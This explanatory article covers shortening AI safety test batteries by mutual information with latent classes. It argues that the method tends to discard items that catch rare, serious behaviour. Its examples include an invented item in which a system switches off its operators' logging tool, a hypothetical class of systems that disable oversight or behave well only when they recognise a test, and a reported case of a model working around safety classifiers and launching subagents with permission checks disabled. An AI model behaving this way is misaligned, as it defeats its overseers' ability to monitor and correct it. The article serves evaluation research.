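# Shortening an AI behavioural test battery by mutual information with latent classes, and what the method misses

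## What a behavioural battery measures and why people shorten it

A behavioural test battery for AI systems is a fixed set of prompts and scenarios, each with a rule for scoring the response. Evaluators give the same battery to many systems to learn how they tend to act. Large batteries hold thousands of items and are expensive to run, so evaluators look for items to drop. One method first uses the systems' responses to infer latent classes, which are groups of systems that respond alike. It then scores each item by its mutual information with the classes, which measures how much the response to that item narrows down which class a system belongs to, and drops the items with low scores. This method is sound for some purposes, but it tends to drop items that detect rare and serious behaviour, which may be the most important items in a safety battery.

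### Systems, items and scores

In behavioural testing, the evaluator supplies an input and records the output without examining the network's internals. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) lists deception, sycophancy, help with destructive acts and resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that try to get round a system's safeguards) among the things evaluators test this way. Some of these tests concern capabilities and others propensities. As Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young explain in *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026), a system may know how to coach somebody through making a bioweapon and still decline to do it. Its knowledge is a capability, and its tendency to decline is a propensity, which is what a behavioural battery mostly measures. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) reports that among systems with similar capabilities, differences in propensity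 also led to predictable differences in how well they did their tasks.

In *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, Romero, Li and colleagues (2026) released 8,376 items covering 28 propensities, from risk aversion to the need for power. Each item describes a situation and offers three options: one serves the stated objective, one follows the propensity under test, and one is wrong for an unrelated reason. Other evaluations let the system talk or act freely. In Petri, an open-source tool from the AI company Anthropic, one AI system converses with the system under test and simulates its tools, and another rates the transcript. In *Bloom*, Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) describe a tool that measures how often and how severely a chosen behaviour appears across automatically generated scenarios. They published results for 16 systems.

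Scores from any format can go into a response table with one row per system and one column per item. The table below is a small, invented example.

| System | Burglary | Process | Myth | Poison | Monitor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| E | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| F | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |

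A 1 means the system gave the response that the scoring rule rewards. For Burglary (a request for help breaking into a house) and Poison (a request for help poisoning a relative), that response is a refusal. Process is a question about how to kill a frozen computer process, which only sounds violent, so a helpful answer scores 1. Myth is a question about a popular misconception, and a truthful answer scores 1. In Monitor, the system gets a coding job that would go faster with the operators' logging tool switched off, and it scores 1 for leaving the tool on.

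A and D have the same total but behave in opposite ways on Burglary and Process. A, B and C are cautious and refuse too much, while D, E and F are permissive and refuse too little.

Real tables look much the same but are larger. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, collected responses from up to 192 systems on eight safety benchmarks totalling 5,255 items. (A benchmark is a published battery, usually with a leaderboard.) They scored each response 0 or 1 by the method its benchmark prescribes: string matching, a trained classifier, or an AI judge. They took one response per cell, but a cell can instead hold the proportion of repeated responses scored 1. *Models*, a textbook chapter on measurement from Stanford AIMS Lab, points out that an AI system, unlike a person with a memory, can face the same item many times and give independent responses.

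### Why evaluators cut items

The cost of a battery depends heavily on what its items require. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes behavioural evaluations as typically fast and inexpensive, which is fair for short questions with reference answers but much less true for agents, systems that work through many steps with tools. Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, cites a cost of roughly $40,000 for one leaderboard covering nine agent benchmarks, with a single run per configuration, and puts the median cost of running one agent on the benchmarks selected from it at about $800. *EarlyEval* (2026) gives a cost above $2,200 for running one expensive system once on one software benchmark. These benchmarks test skill, but safety scenarios with tools and many steps require the same kind of costly run.

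Judging the responses costs extra. In *EVA-Bench* (2026), a test of voice agents, four of the main metrics need an AI judge, and the full design calls for 1,875 conversations per system. At the stated average of four to five minutes each, that is about 125 to 156 hours of conversation to judge.

Using cheaper items doesn't solve the problem, because they may measure the wrong thing. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young argue that a system's answer to a short hypothetical, such as choosing whether a babysitter keeps a child safe or exposes it to something lethal, is unlikely to represent what an agent built on that system would do with real emails, files and tools, though they concede that the question is empirically open. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) adds that behavioural evaluations cover only a small fraction of the settings a system may meet in use, and that long, tool-using interactions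 are the most expensive to construct. There is therefore a reasonable safety argument for shortening a battery, as well as a financial one, because money saved on redundant items can pay for scenarios that nobody has yet tested.

A battery may also need to be run many times. Developers save snapshots of a system during training, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, and each snapshot is a candidate for testing. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues want short tests for checking these snapshots and for catching changes caused by fine-tuning, a new system prompt or compression of the weights. Money is also a constraint for outside researchers. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the average price of running one popular coding benchmark had stayed roughly constant, but that the price for some systems had risen to thousands of dollars, a burden on small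 academic groups that want to test many systems.

The last reason is that many items seem not to help distinguish between systems. In the invented table every system refuses Poison, so that column cannot help to tell them apart. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues removed items that were unanswered or did not vary across their systems, which reduced the suite from 5,255 items to 5,067. Near-unanimity is far more common than unanimity. Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) found in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* that 67 of 77 systems scored above 0.95 on a benchmark of 1,000 hostile dialogues written by people. They estimate that running modern safety suites in full takes on the order of 100,000 responses, most of which contribute little to a ranking. On most of the benchmarks they tried, they could reduce the amount of testing by 80% or more.

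### Groups or a line

To identify redundant items, an evaluator needs a statistical model of how systems produce responses. The mutual-information method depends on a latent class model, which sorts systems into groups. Most published work on shortening safety batteries is based on item response theory (IRT), which places systems along a line.

A latent class model has two sets of numbers. Each class $k$ has a class share $\pi_k$, the proportion of systems that belong to it, and for each item $j$ it has a probability $\omega_{jk}$ that a member scores 1. The probability of a whole row of scores $x_1,\dots,x_J$ is then

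$$P(x_1,\dots,x_J)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\pi_k\prod_{j=1}^{J}\omega_{jk}^{x_j}(1-\omega_{jk})^{1-x_j}.$$

Inside the sum, the formula multiplies the probabilities of each response for a member of class $k$. This is valid only under local independence, the assumption that once the class is known, the response to one item doesn't help predict the response to another.

A hypothetical example from Masyn (2013), in *Latent Class Analysis and Finite Mixture Modeling*, illustrates the assumption. Three classes make up 70%, 20% and 10% of a population. Their members score 1 on one item with probability 0.9, 0.1 and 0.9, and on a second item with probability 0.8, 0.2 and 0.9. Across the whole population, 74% score 1 on the first item and 69% on the second, so about 51% would score 1 on both if the items were independent. The formula gives 59%. The items are unrelated within each class, so the extra eight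 points come entirely from mixing classes that differ on both items. Fitting a latent class model reverses this reasoning by using the associations between columns to infer classes that would explain them. Masyn suggests that a researcher might revise or eliminate another item in the example, whose probabilities of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 hardly separate the classes.

IRT replaces the classes with a continuous trait. In its two-parameter version, system $i$ has an ability $\theta_i$, and item $j$ has a difficulty $b_j$ and a discrimination $a_j$:

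$$P(x_{ij}=1)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a_j(\theta_i-b_j)}}.$$

"Ability", a term from school testing, means on a safety benchmark the tendency to give the response that the benchmark rewards. An item's difficulty is the ability at which a system has an even chance of scoring 1, and its discrimination sets how sharply that chance changes near that point. With a discrimination of 2, a system one unit above the difficulty scores 1 with probability 0.88 and a system one unit below with probability 0.12. With a discrimination of 0.5, the probabilities are 0.62 and 0.38, so the item barely distinguishes the two systems. Local independence is again an assumption, now conditional on ability instead of class. The Stanford chapter warns that it can fail when items share a reading passage or a prompt template.

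If a model places systems on a line and every discrimination is positive, a system with higher ability has a better chance on every item. No such ordering fits the invented table, where the cautious systems do better on Burglary and worse on Process. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found the same tension in real data, where abilities on two benchmarks that reward refusing harmful requests correlated at between −0.67 and −0.77 with ability on one that rewards answering harmless ones. A latent class model can fit such data because each class can have any pattern of probabilities. But it treats all members of a class as interchangeable, so it describes systems that differ by degrees poorly.

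IRT also has a measure of how useful an item is, called Fisher information, which is how precisely the item measures ability at a given point on the ability scale. It is different from mutual information.

### Uncertainty in bits

Entropy measures how uncertain a variable is. For a coin that lands heads with probability $p$ it is

$$H=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, the uncertainty that one evenly balanced yes-or-no question removes. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time has 0.47 bits, since anyone who bets on heads will usually be right, and at 99% heads the figure falls to 0.08. Tails from that last coin would be a great surprise, but entropy is an average over throws, and something that happens once in a hundred throws adds little to it.

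Mutual information is the expected fall in entropy, or uncertainty, about one variable from observing another. If half of all systems are cautious and half permissive, the class of a new system is as uncertain as a fair coin toss, which is 1 bit. Suppose 90% of cautious systems score 1 on an item and only 10% of permissive ones do. Either score then shifts the odds to nine to one in favour of one class, which leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty, so the item has removed 0.53 bits. An item like Myth, on which two thirds of each class score 1, leaves the odds unchanged and removes no uncertainty, even though scores on it vary between systems.

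### What the short battery has to do

Whether an item can be dropped depends on what the shortened battery is for. Often the aim is to reproduce the full battery's total score or its ranking of systems, but a reduced set that preserves the ranking may still predict the scores poorly. Across eight agent benchmarks and several ways of splitting the data, Ndzomga found that reduced sets kept the rank correlation with the full results between 0.90 and 0.96, while the share of variation in scores that they could predict fell from 0.90 to 0.54 in the worst case. A shortened battery that closely reproduces the full battery's results also reproduces its faults. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues caution that a reduced test does not show that the full benchmark predicts safety in deployment.

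An evaluator may instead need a short battery to assign systems to classes. In the invented table, Burglary alone is enough to do this, so Process adds no information about a system's class.

A battery may also have to detect a dangerous behaviour. Only system F fails Monitor. This suggests that F is permissive, but Burglary already shows which of the six systems are permissive, so Monitor adds nothing to the sorting. Dropping it would change the totals in this five-item table, but in a battery of 500 items, dropping one such item would move a system's average by at most about 0.2 percentage points. An evaluator who only wanted to sort systems or estimate their averages could therefore delete it from a large battery with little loss. But Monitor is the only item in the table that shows a system switching off its operators' oversight. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young note in a footnote that,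 where safety is concerned, a few deviations from good behaviour can weigh heavily in the overall judgement.

Such behaviour can be rare because few systems show it, or because a system shows it in few of its responses. Anthropic's system card reports an example of the second kind. Monitoring of internal use found Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers, and launching subordinate agents with permission checks disabled, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. According to Anthropic, the aim each time was to finish the user's task.

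An invented population of 1,000 systems shows the conflict when dangerous systems are rare. It has 495 systems in a cautious class, 495 in a permissive class and 10 in a dangerous class, whose members handle everyday requests unremarkably but will disable oversight when they get the chance. The entropy of class membership is 1.07 bits, barely more than the 1 bit for two equal classes with no dangerous systems. Nearly all of the uncertainty is about which systems are cautious and which are permissive, so an item that identifies the ten dangerous systems but doesn't distinguish among the other 990 can remove very little of it.

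## Collecting responses and fitting the latent classes

The classes in the invented population of 1,000 systems were known in advance. A real evaluator has only a response table and must infer from it how many classes there are, how large each one is and how its members respond to each item. The systems whose responses fill the table are called the calibration cohort.

### Which systems, and how many responses

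Class shares describe the cohort and nothing wider. As Sorgente, Caliciuri and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review of latent class analysis in psychology*, point out, a class that is rare in an unrepresentative sample may be common in the population. The cohort should therefore resemble the systems that the short battery will later test. (Classes absent from the cohort altogether are a separate problem.)

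Researchers usually trim a cohort before fitting a model. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) used 114 systems, chosen so that no two had scores correlating at 0.8 or more. Liu, Xu and Gu (2026), in *Scalable Text-Embedding-informed Cognitive Diagnosis of Large Language Models*, started with 4,491 systems and 1,324 hard mathematics problems. They removed every system and every problem with under 5% correct answers, which left 2,765 systems and 903 problems.

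Both rules make sense for tests of skill but are risky for a behavioural battery. If a fine-tuned copy of a system differed from the original only in switching off oversight, the two would agree on nearly every item, and a correlation limit would discard one of them. The safety counterpart of the 5% rule would drop items that almost every system passes, including those that detect rare behaviour.

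The next choice is how many responses to draw per item. If a system refuses a request 70% of the time, a single draw will show compliance 30% of the time. Repeated draws reduce this noise, but they don't substitute for more systems. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) compared errors on rough numerical estimates across four data sets. Errors correlated at 0.73 to 0.91 between two draws from the same system, and at 0.37 to 0.60 between draws from different systems. Ten draws should therefore go into one cell as a count, such as 7 refusals out of 10, rather than into ten rows.

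With count data, drawing more responses per item can produce more classes even though the systems haven't changed, because the model gives all members of a class the same probability on each item. Systems that refuse 60% and 75% of the time look much the same after a single draw, but a thousand draws make the difference clear, and the fit improves if they go into separate classes.

Many scoring rules produce grades instead of a 0 or 1. For example, a judge might mark each response as a refusal (0), partial help (1) or full help (2). Reducing these grades to a 0 or 1 means merging partial help with either refusal or full help, and the two options group the systems differently. The evaluator should therefore choose one before seeing the classes, and try the other too. Keeping all three grades avoids this choice but requires estimating two probabilities per class and item instead of one. Qing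 (2026), in *Goodness-of-Fit Tests for Latent Class Models with Ordinal Categorical Data*, uses a model that needs only one, because it treats a grade from 0 to 2 as the number of successes in two trials. In this model, the average grade determines how often each grade occurs. A class with an average of 1 must give partial help half the time, so the model cannot describe a class that refuses half the time and helps fully the other half.

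### Fitting by the EM algorithm

The evaluator could estimate the response probabilities by counting if each system's class were known, and could just as easily work out each system's likely class if the probabilities were known. With neither known, the expectation–maximisation (EM) algorithm starts from a guess and alternates between the two calculations.

The first calculation, the E-step, gives the probability $r_{ik}$ that system $i$ belongs to class $k$, using the current class shares $\pi_k$ and response probabilities $\omega_{jk}$:

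$$r_{ik}=\frac{\pi_k\prod_j \omega_{jk}^{x_{ij}}(1-\omega_{jk})^{1-x_{ij}}}{\sum_{l}\pi_l\prod_j \omega_{jl}^{x_{ij}}(1-\omega_{jl})^{1-x_{ij}}}.$$

The M-step then re-estimates the shares and probabilities, counting each system partly in each class:

$$\pi_k=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i r_{ik},\qquad \omega_{jk}=\frac{\sum_i r_{ik}x_{ij}}{\sum_i r_{ik}}.$$

In the invented table of six systems, for example, the fit starts with two equal classes, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 on Burglary and 0.5 on everything else. Systems A, B and C refuse the burglary request, so each has a 0.6 probability of belonging to class 1, while D, E and F each have 0.4. The M-step then moves the probabilities on Process to 0.4 and 0.6, because A, B and C are the systems that fail it. Both items now support the same grouping, so the next E-step raises the probability of class 1 to 0.71 for A, B and C, and lowers it to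 about 0.33 for D and E and to 0.23 for F, which also failed Monitor. Further rounds separate the two groups completely.

Each round improves the fit or leaves it unchanged, but the algorithm can stop at a solution that is better than those nearby but not the best overall. If both classes start with identical probabilities, for example, they stay identical. The standard precaution is to run the algorithm from many random starting points and check that the best result recurs. Sorgente and colleagues report that recommendations range from 50–100 starts to 2,000 for complex models. Of the 313 analyses they reviewed, 84% did not report their starting values, so readers could not tell whether the researchers had taken this precaution.

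### How many classes

The EM algorithm needs the number of classes in advance. Evaluators usually fit one class, then two, then three, and compare the results by the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

$$\mathrm{BIC}=-2\ln L+r\ln n,$$

where $L$ is the likelihood of the table under the fitted model, $r$ the number of estimated parameters and $n$ the number of systems. The lowest value wins. Extra classes always improve the first term, and the second charges for them. With $J$ items scored 0 or 1, each new class costs $J+1$ parameters.

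For the invented table, BIC is 38.6 with one class and 39.5 with two, so it selects one class, despite the perfect split on Burglary and Process. With only six systems, the second class doesn't improve the fit enough to offset the penalty for its extra parameters. If the evaluator first removes Poison, the values become 36.8 and 35.9, and BIC selects two classes. Poison affects the choice even though its responses don't vary, because it adds a parameter to each class without improving the fit.

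Real cohorts have the same problem on a larger scale. Sorgente and colleagues cite recommended minimums of 300 to 500 cases, and simulations in which BIC found too few classes when there were fewer than 300 cases. The median study they reviewed had 1,234 participants and between nine and ten items. The safety suite of Fonseca Rivera and colleagues has far more items than cases, with up to 192 systems and 5,067 usable items. For a table of that size, the penalty for one more class adds about 26,600 to BIC. Suppose that five of the 192 systems fail 50 items that the other 187 all pass, and otherwise behave like them. Giving the five their own class lowers BIC by about 2,300 through better fit on those 50 items, and by perhaps another 5,000 through fitting chance differences on the rest. These reductions are much smaller than the penalty, so selecting the number of classes by BIC leaves the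 five dangerous systems inside a larger class.

There is little theory to rely on. Qing notes that BIC's behaviour when the number of items grows with the sample remains largely unexplored. The guarantees for Qing's own test assume that no class is too small and that $JK\ln(JK)/n$ shrinks towards zero. With three classes and the safety suite's dimensions, it is about 760. A practical response is to fit the classes on a few dozen chosen items, or on summary scores for groups of similar items, and then score the whole battery against those classes.

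Bayesian sampling can estimate the number of classes and their membership in one run. *Fast sampling and model selection for Bayesian mixture models* (Newman, 2025) describes a sampler that picks a class at random and removes one member. It then calculates how well that member's responses fit each existing class and a new class of its own, and places it in one of these at random, favouring the better fits. A class that loses its last member disappears. Over many steps, the proportion of time spent with three classes estimates the probability that there are three. The sampler consistently recovered the correct number of classes in synthetic tests. Its main attraction for an evaluator is that it shows how uncertain the number of classes is. If two, three and four classes are all plausible, a ranking of items that holds only for three deserves little trust.

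The classes need inspection whichever method produced them. Many guides reject solutions in which a class has under 5% of the sample or fewer than 50 members, since such a class may be a quirk of the data. In a cohort of 192 systems, the first rule excludes any class of nine or fewer, and the second allows at most three classes. But a very small class may be exactly what a safety evaluator hopes to find, so it is better to examine its members' transcripts than to discard it automatically.

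Another check is to plot each class's probabilities across the items. If the lines run roughly parallel, the classes probably represent levels of a single trait. Statisticians call this the salsa effect, after mild, medium and hot salsa. Item response theory (IRT) would describe such a cohort better than latent classes.

### Near copies in the cohort

BIC and Newman's sampler both treat the systems as independent draws from a population, but many AI systems share a base model, training data or a developer, and some are almost the same system under two names. Entering each of the six invented systems twice doubles the fit term but raises the penalty per parameter only from $\ln 6$ to $\ln 12$. BIC for the full five-item table becomes 71.8 with one class and 66.9 with two, so it now favours two classes instead of one, even though the duplicates add no new evidence.

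Measured similarity between real systems is high. *Hidden Clones* (2026) examined 17 systems that answer questions about images and estimated that they were statistically equivalent to fewer than three independent ones. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of systems from three developers correlated at 0.77 on average, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among people. Some of this similarity is harmless here because it comes from questions that are hard for every system, which a latent class model allows for by giving each item its own probabilities. Similarity that remains within a class is harmful, such as when two fine-tuned versions of one base model refuse the same odd requests.

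The evidence is mixed on whether developer names identify the near copies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more similar errors among systems that shared a developer or a base architecture, and also among more accurate systems. *Hidden Clones* found a correlation of 0.67 within families and 0.53 across them. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* did not find systems from the same family distinguishably more alike than others. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found that the two different systems with the most similar errors came from different families, Gemma and Qwen, though it compared only a few systems.

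All these studies used tasks with right answers. Refusals might depend more on the developer, because each developer writes its own refusal policy. An evaluator can test this by refitting the classes without one developer's systems. If a class disappears, it mostly described that developer's systems.

### Testing latent classes against true records

There is rarely an independent record of which class an AI system really belongs to, but a survey of university graduates provides a useful substitute. In *Good item or bad—can latent class analysis tell?*, Kreuter, Yan and Tourangeau (2008) asked University of Maryland alumni three questions, one deliberately vague, about whether they had ever received a D or F. They fitted two latent classes to 954 people's answers and compared the results with the official transcripts.

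| Question | Denied a bad grade, by transcript | Denied a bad grade, by latent class model |
|---|---|---|
| Ever received a D or F | 26% | 2% |
| Ever received an "unsatisfactory or failing" grade (vague) | 59% | 45% |
| Worst grade received | 25% | 1% |

The percentages are shares of the alumni who had received a D or F. The model correctly identified the vague question as the worst, and its estimate that 55% of the alumni had received a D or F was fairly close to the true 60%. But it estimated that the other two questions were almost free of error, when a quarter of the alumni with a D or F had answered them falsely.

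The likely reason is that local independence fails. Someone who hides a bad grade in one answer will probably hide it in the next, and a model that assumes independent errors classifies those consistent denials as true. The model would make the same error with a system that behaves well whenever it recognises a test, and assign it to the class of well-behaved systems.

These errors carry over into mutual information. Using the model's estimates, we calculate that the first question provides 0.84 bits about class membership and the vague one 0.30. Using the transcripts, we calculate that they provide 0.42 and 0.18 bits about who really had a bad grade. The model's estimates put the two questions in the right order but are about twice as high as they should be. That error is tolerable for ranking items but not for deciding when a battery is good enough.

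The ranking of the questions can also be wrong. Kreuter and colleagues fitted models with only two questions at a time, which need extra assumptions about how subgroups of respondents differ. When both assumptions were false, the vague question ranked best.

### Noise items and circular classes

A battery may contain many items unrelated to the classes. Huang, Botter and Sturm (2026), in *A comparison of three approaches for clustering polytomous data*, studied how much such "masking" items interfere with clustering. They simulated 729 combinations of conditions, with 250 to 1,000 respondents in two to four groups, 10 to 30 useful items and up to 10 noise items. The noise items had a statistically significant but small effect on how well the methods recovered the groups. Latent class analysis with BIC did best, while AIC, which has a lighter penalty, tended to find too many classes.

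This is only partly reassuring, because no simulated table had more noise items than useful ones, and the smallest group made up 10% of the respondents. Finch (2019), in *A Comparison of Clustering Methods when Group Sizes are Unequal*, notes that many clustering methods have difficulty when groups differ greatly in size. Random noise is also less of a problem than a block of items that consistently measures something else. Random items don't agree with each other, but the items in such a block do, so the classes can end up reflecting what the block measures.

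Suppose a battery has 40 items about refusing requests and 10 about respecting oversight. Half of the systems are cautious about requests and half are permissive, and within each half, equal numbers respect and disregard oversight. The refusal items form 780 associated pairs and the oversight items only 45, so a two-class model fits best by splitting the systems on refusal. Every oversight item then has zero mutual information with the classes, and the procedure marks all ten for deletion. With 40 oversight items and 10 refusal items, it would mark the refusal items instead. A four-class model would capture both distinctions if the cohort were large enough to support it.

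The procedure is therefore circular, because the items determine the classes and the classes then determine which items to keep. A high score means that an item is strongly related to whatever the battery mostly measures. This is a particular problem for safety batteries because, as Spagliardi and colleagues observe, safety benchmarks target many different kinds of harm rather than one common competence.

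A battery may also mostly measure something other than what its label suggests. *BenchMIRT* (2026), from the non-profit research institute Ai2, applied a version of IRT with several traits to 100 systems and more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks. The method used no information about the purpose of any benchmark, and it found two main traits, which Ai2 identified as general reasoning and safety. Scores on WMDP, which tests for hazardous knowledge and rewards systems for not supplying it, correlated at −0.89 with general reasoning and only 0.21 with safety, so systems that reasoned better mostly did worse on it. Scores on BBQ, a test of social bias, correlated at 0.85 with reasoning. If a battery were full of such items, the latent classes could easily just separate strong systems from weak ones, and "safety" items would have high mutual information with the classes because they distinguish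 the two groups. Ai2 acknowledges that a different mix of benchmarks might have produced different traits.

Personality-style questionnaires have a similar weakness. Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, gave 45 questionnaires to 50 systems and found that a single component accounted for 47.1% of the variation in scores. This component partly reflected how readily a system endorses statements about feelings and bodily experiences, a tendency most of the questionnaires were not designed to measure. Classes fitted to those answers would probably separate systems by that tendency.

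### Skill profiles and known groups

The closest work on discrete classes of AI systems classifies them by skill, using cognitive diagnosis models from educational testing. These models describe each respondent by which skills it has, so each possible combination of skills is in effect a latent class. A table called the Q-matrix lists the skills each item requires. In the version that Liu and colleagues used, a system needs every skill an item requires to have a good chance of answering it correctly, with allowance for slips and lucky guesses.

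They grouped their 903 mathematics problems into 28 skills by how similar the text of the problems and solutions was, and then used the responses to correct the grouping. Using the text reduces the circularity a little, because it is evidence from outside the response table. With 28 skills there are about 268 million possible profiles, so they estimated each system's profile directly instead of estimating the share of systems with each profile.

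The profiles show differences that a total score hides. Systems based on DeepSeek had an average mastery of 0.58 on common divisors and multiples but 0.20 on vector operations. But average mastery ranked the systems almost exactly as plain accuracy did (correlation 0.96), so much of what the 28 skills captured was a single overall level. *SkillEval* (2026) applied the same family of statistical models to 9,523 items and 100 skills. On one item that required either of two skills, systems with only the first succeeded 97% of the time, systems with only the second 42%, and systems with neither 12%. Profiling a new system requires its answers to all 9,523 items, so the method explains results but does not shorten the test. Both studies measured capabilities, and we don't yet know whether propensities divide as neatly.

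Liu and colleagues compared their profiles across known families of base models. An evaluator could go further and replace the latent classes with known groups, sorting systems by developer, base model, or whether they had safety training. That removes the need for EM, BIC and random starts, and the groups no longer depend on the battery. But known groups may not match behaviour. *Hidden Clones* clustered its 17 systems by their answers into eight groups, the same as the number of real families. Agreement between the clusters and the families was 0.42, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match.

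Whether to use known developers as the classes or fit the classes to behaviour depends on what the evaluator wants to learn. Items that separate known developers are useful for detecting that a supplier has swapped one system for another. They are less useful for finding that two products from the same developer respond differently to oversight. Finding that requires classes fitted to behaviour and enough oversight items to show the difference.

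## Scoring each item by its mutual information with the classes

An item's score is the mutual information between the response to the item, $Y$, and the class, $C$. A fitted latent class model supplies the class shares $\pi_k$ and response probabilities $\omega_{jk}$ needed to compute it.

### The formula and a worked example

An evaluator who doesn't know a system's class should expect it to score 1 with the pooled probability

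$$p_j=\sum_k \pi_k\,\omega_{jk}.$$

Write $h(p)$ for the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability $p$. Before the evaluator knows the class, the uncertainty about the response is $H(Y)=h(p_j)$. For a system known to be in class $k$ it is $h(\omega_{jk})$, and the average of these over the classes, weighted by their shares, is $H(Y|C)$. Mutual information is the difference:

$$I(Y;C)=H(Y)-H(Y|C)=h(p_j)-\sum_k \pi_k\,h(\omega_{jk}).$$

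Mutual information measures how much knowing the class reduces uncertainty about the response. It also measures how much knowing the response reduces uncertainty about the class, which is what an evaluator wants to know, because the two amounts are equal. Holopainen, Metsämuuronen and colleagues (2026), in *Mutual Information as a Tool for Optimal Classification*, list this symmetry among the measure's basic properties. Mutual information is also never negative, and it is zero only when the response and the class are independent. An item scored 0 or 1 can provide at most 1 bit.

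In the invented population of 1,000 systems, 49.5% are in a cautious class, 49.5% in a permissive class and 1% in a dangerous class. Suppose 80% of cautious systems, 20% of permissive systems and 50% of dangerous systems answer "yes" to an item. The pooled probability of a "yes" is $0.495\times0.8+0.495\times0.2+0.01\times0.5=0.5$, so $H(Y)$ is 1 bit. Since $h(0.8)$ and $h(0.2)$ are both 0.722 and $h(0.5)$ is 1, $H(Y|C)$ is $0.99\times0.722+0.01\times1=0.725$ bits. The item therefore scores $1-0.725=0.275$ bits, about a quarter of the 1.07 bits of uncertainty about the class.

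Working in the other direction gives the same result. After a "yes", the probability that the system is cautious rises from 49.5% to 79.2%, and the probability that it is permissive falls to 19.8%. A "no" swaps these two probabilities. After either answer, the remaining uncertainty is 0.796 bits, again 0.275 less than before. But the probability that the system is dangerous stays at 1% whatever the answer, so this item is useless for finding dangerous systems despite its fairly high score.

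Rearranging the formula shows how much each class contributes to the score:

$$I(Y;C)=\sum_k \pi_k\,D(\omega_{jk}\,\|\,p_j),\qquad D(\omega\,\|\,p)=\omega\log_2\frac{\omega}{p}+(1-\omega)\log_2\frac{1-\omega}{1-p}.$$

$D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one class's responses depart from the pooled responses. Splitting each logarithm of a ratio into a difference of two logarithms gives back the first expression. The terms containing $\omega_{jk}$ add up to $-H(Y|C)$, and the terms containing $p_j$ add up to $H(Y)$ because the share-weighted average of the $\omega_{jk}$ is $p_j$. In the example, the two ordinary classes each have a divergence of 0.278 and the dangerous class has none, so the total is $0.99\times0.278=0.275$. The formula multiplies the dangerous class's divergence by 0.01, however unusual its behaviour.

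Items with more than two grades need only the general entropy formula, which sums $-p\log_2 p$ over all possible responses. Merging grades can never raise an item's score, and may reduce it to zero. Suppose one class refuses 70% of the time, helps partially 10% and helps fully 20%, while an equally large class refuses 10% of the time, helps partially 70% and helps fully 20%. With all three grades, the item provides 0.37 bits. Merging partial with full help lowers this to 0.30 bits. Merging partial help with refusal lowers it to zero, because both classes then have 80% of responses in one category and 20% in the other. A low score may therefore be a reason to change the scoring rule rather than drop the item. In *Assessing the assessment*, Walsh and Holmes (2019) used mutual information to judge how much each answer option in a physics test revealed about the abilities the test was designed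 to measure.

### From experiments to software

The idea of valuing a measurement by the information it provides comes from the statistician Dennis Lindley. In *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment* (1956), he used Shannon's work on communication to measure how much an experiment would reveal about an unknown quantity, given the experimenter's prior beliefs. *On the Sample Information About Parameter and Prediction* (Ebrahimi, Soofi and Soyer, 2010) describes the measure as widely used, including for designing experiments. In a battery, each item is an experiment, the class is the unknown quantity, and the class shares are the prior beliefs.

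Lindley intended the measure for experiments meant to gain knowledge rather than to reach decisions. This matters for a safety battery because mutual information does not reflect how serious each mistake would be. An evaluator deciding whether to release a system cares much more about mistaking a dangerous system for a cautious one than about mistaking a permissive one for a cautious one.

An item's score depends on the prior class shares. The earlier item on which 90% of cautious and 10% of permissive systems score 1 provides 0.53 bits when the two classes are equally large, but only 0.21 bits when nine systems in ten are cautious. Evaluators should therefore not compare scores from different cohorts as if they were fixed properties of the items. Some comparisons hold for any class shares, and Lindley used the measure to make comparisons of this kind between pairs of experiments. For example,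 a noisier copy of an item never provides more information than the original. If a careless judge reverses one score in ten, the probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 become 0.82 and 0.18, and the score for equal classes falls from 0.53 to 0.32 bits.

A version of the measure is available in Mplus, a commercial program for fitting latent class and related models. Asparouhov and Muthén (2018), in *Variable-Specific Entropy Contribution*, define a score for each item as

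$$E_j=1-\frac{H(C|Y_j)}{\log_2 K},$$

where $H(C|Y_j)$ is the average uncertainty about the class that remains after seeing the response to item $j$, and $K$ is the number of classes. Somewhat confusingly, the program calls this quantity "entropy", although higher values mean less uncertainty. Asparouhov and Muthén tried the score on simulated data in which two of the variables had no connection with the classes, and those two came out lowest. They advise that an item with a score near 0 can probably go.

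This advice works only if the classes are about equally large, because $\log_2 K$ is the entropy of $K$ equal classes and unequal classes have less. In the invented population, $\log_2 3$ is 1.58 bits but the class entropy is only 1.07 bits, so an item that carries no information about the classes scores $1-1.07/1.58=0.32$. The item from the worked example scores 0.50. An evaluator who waited for scores near 0 would never drop an item. The ranking is unaffected because $E_j$ increases linearly with mutual information, so the evaluator can subtract the score of a useless item from each score and compare the results.

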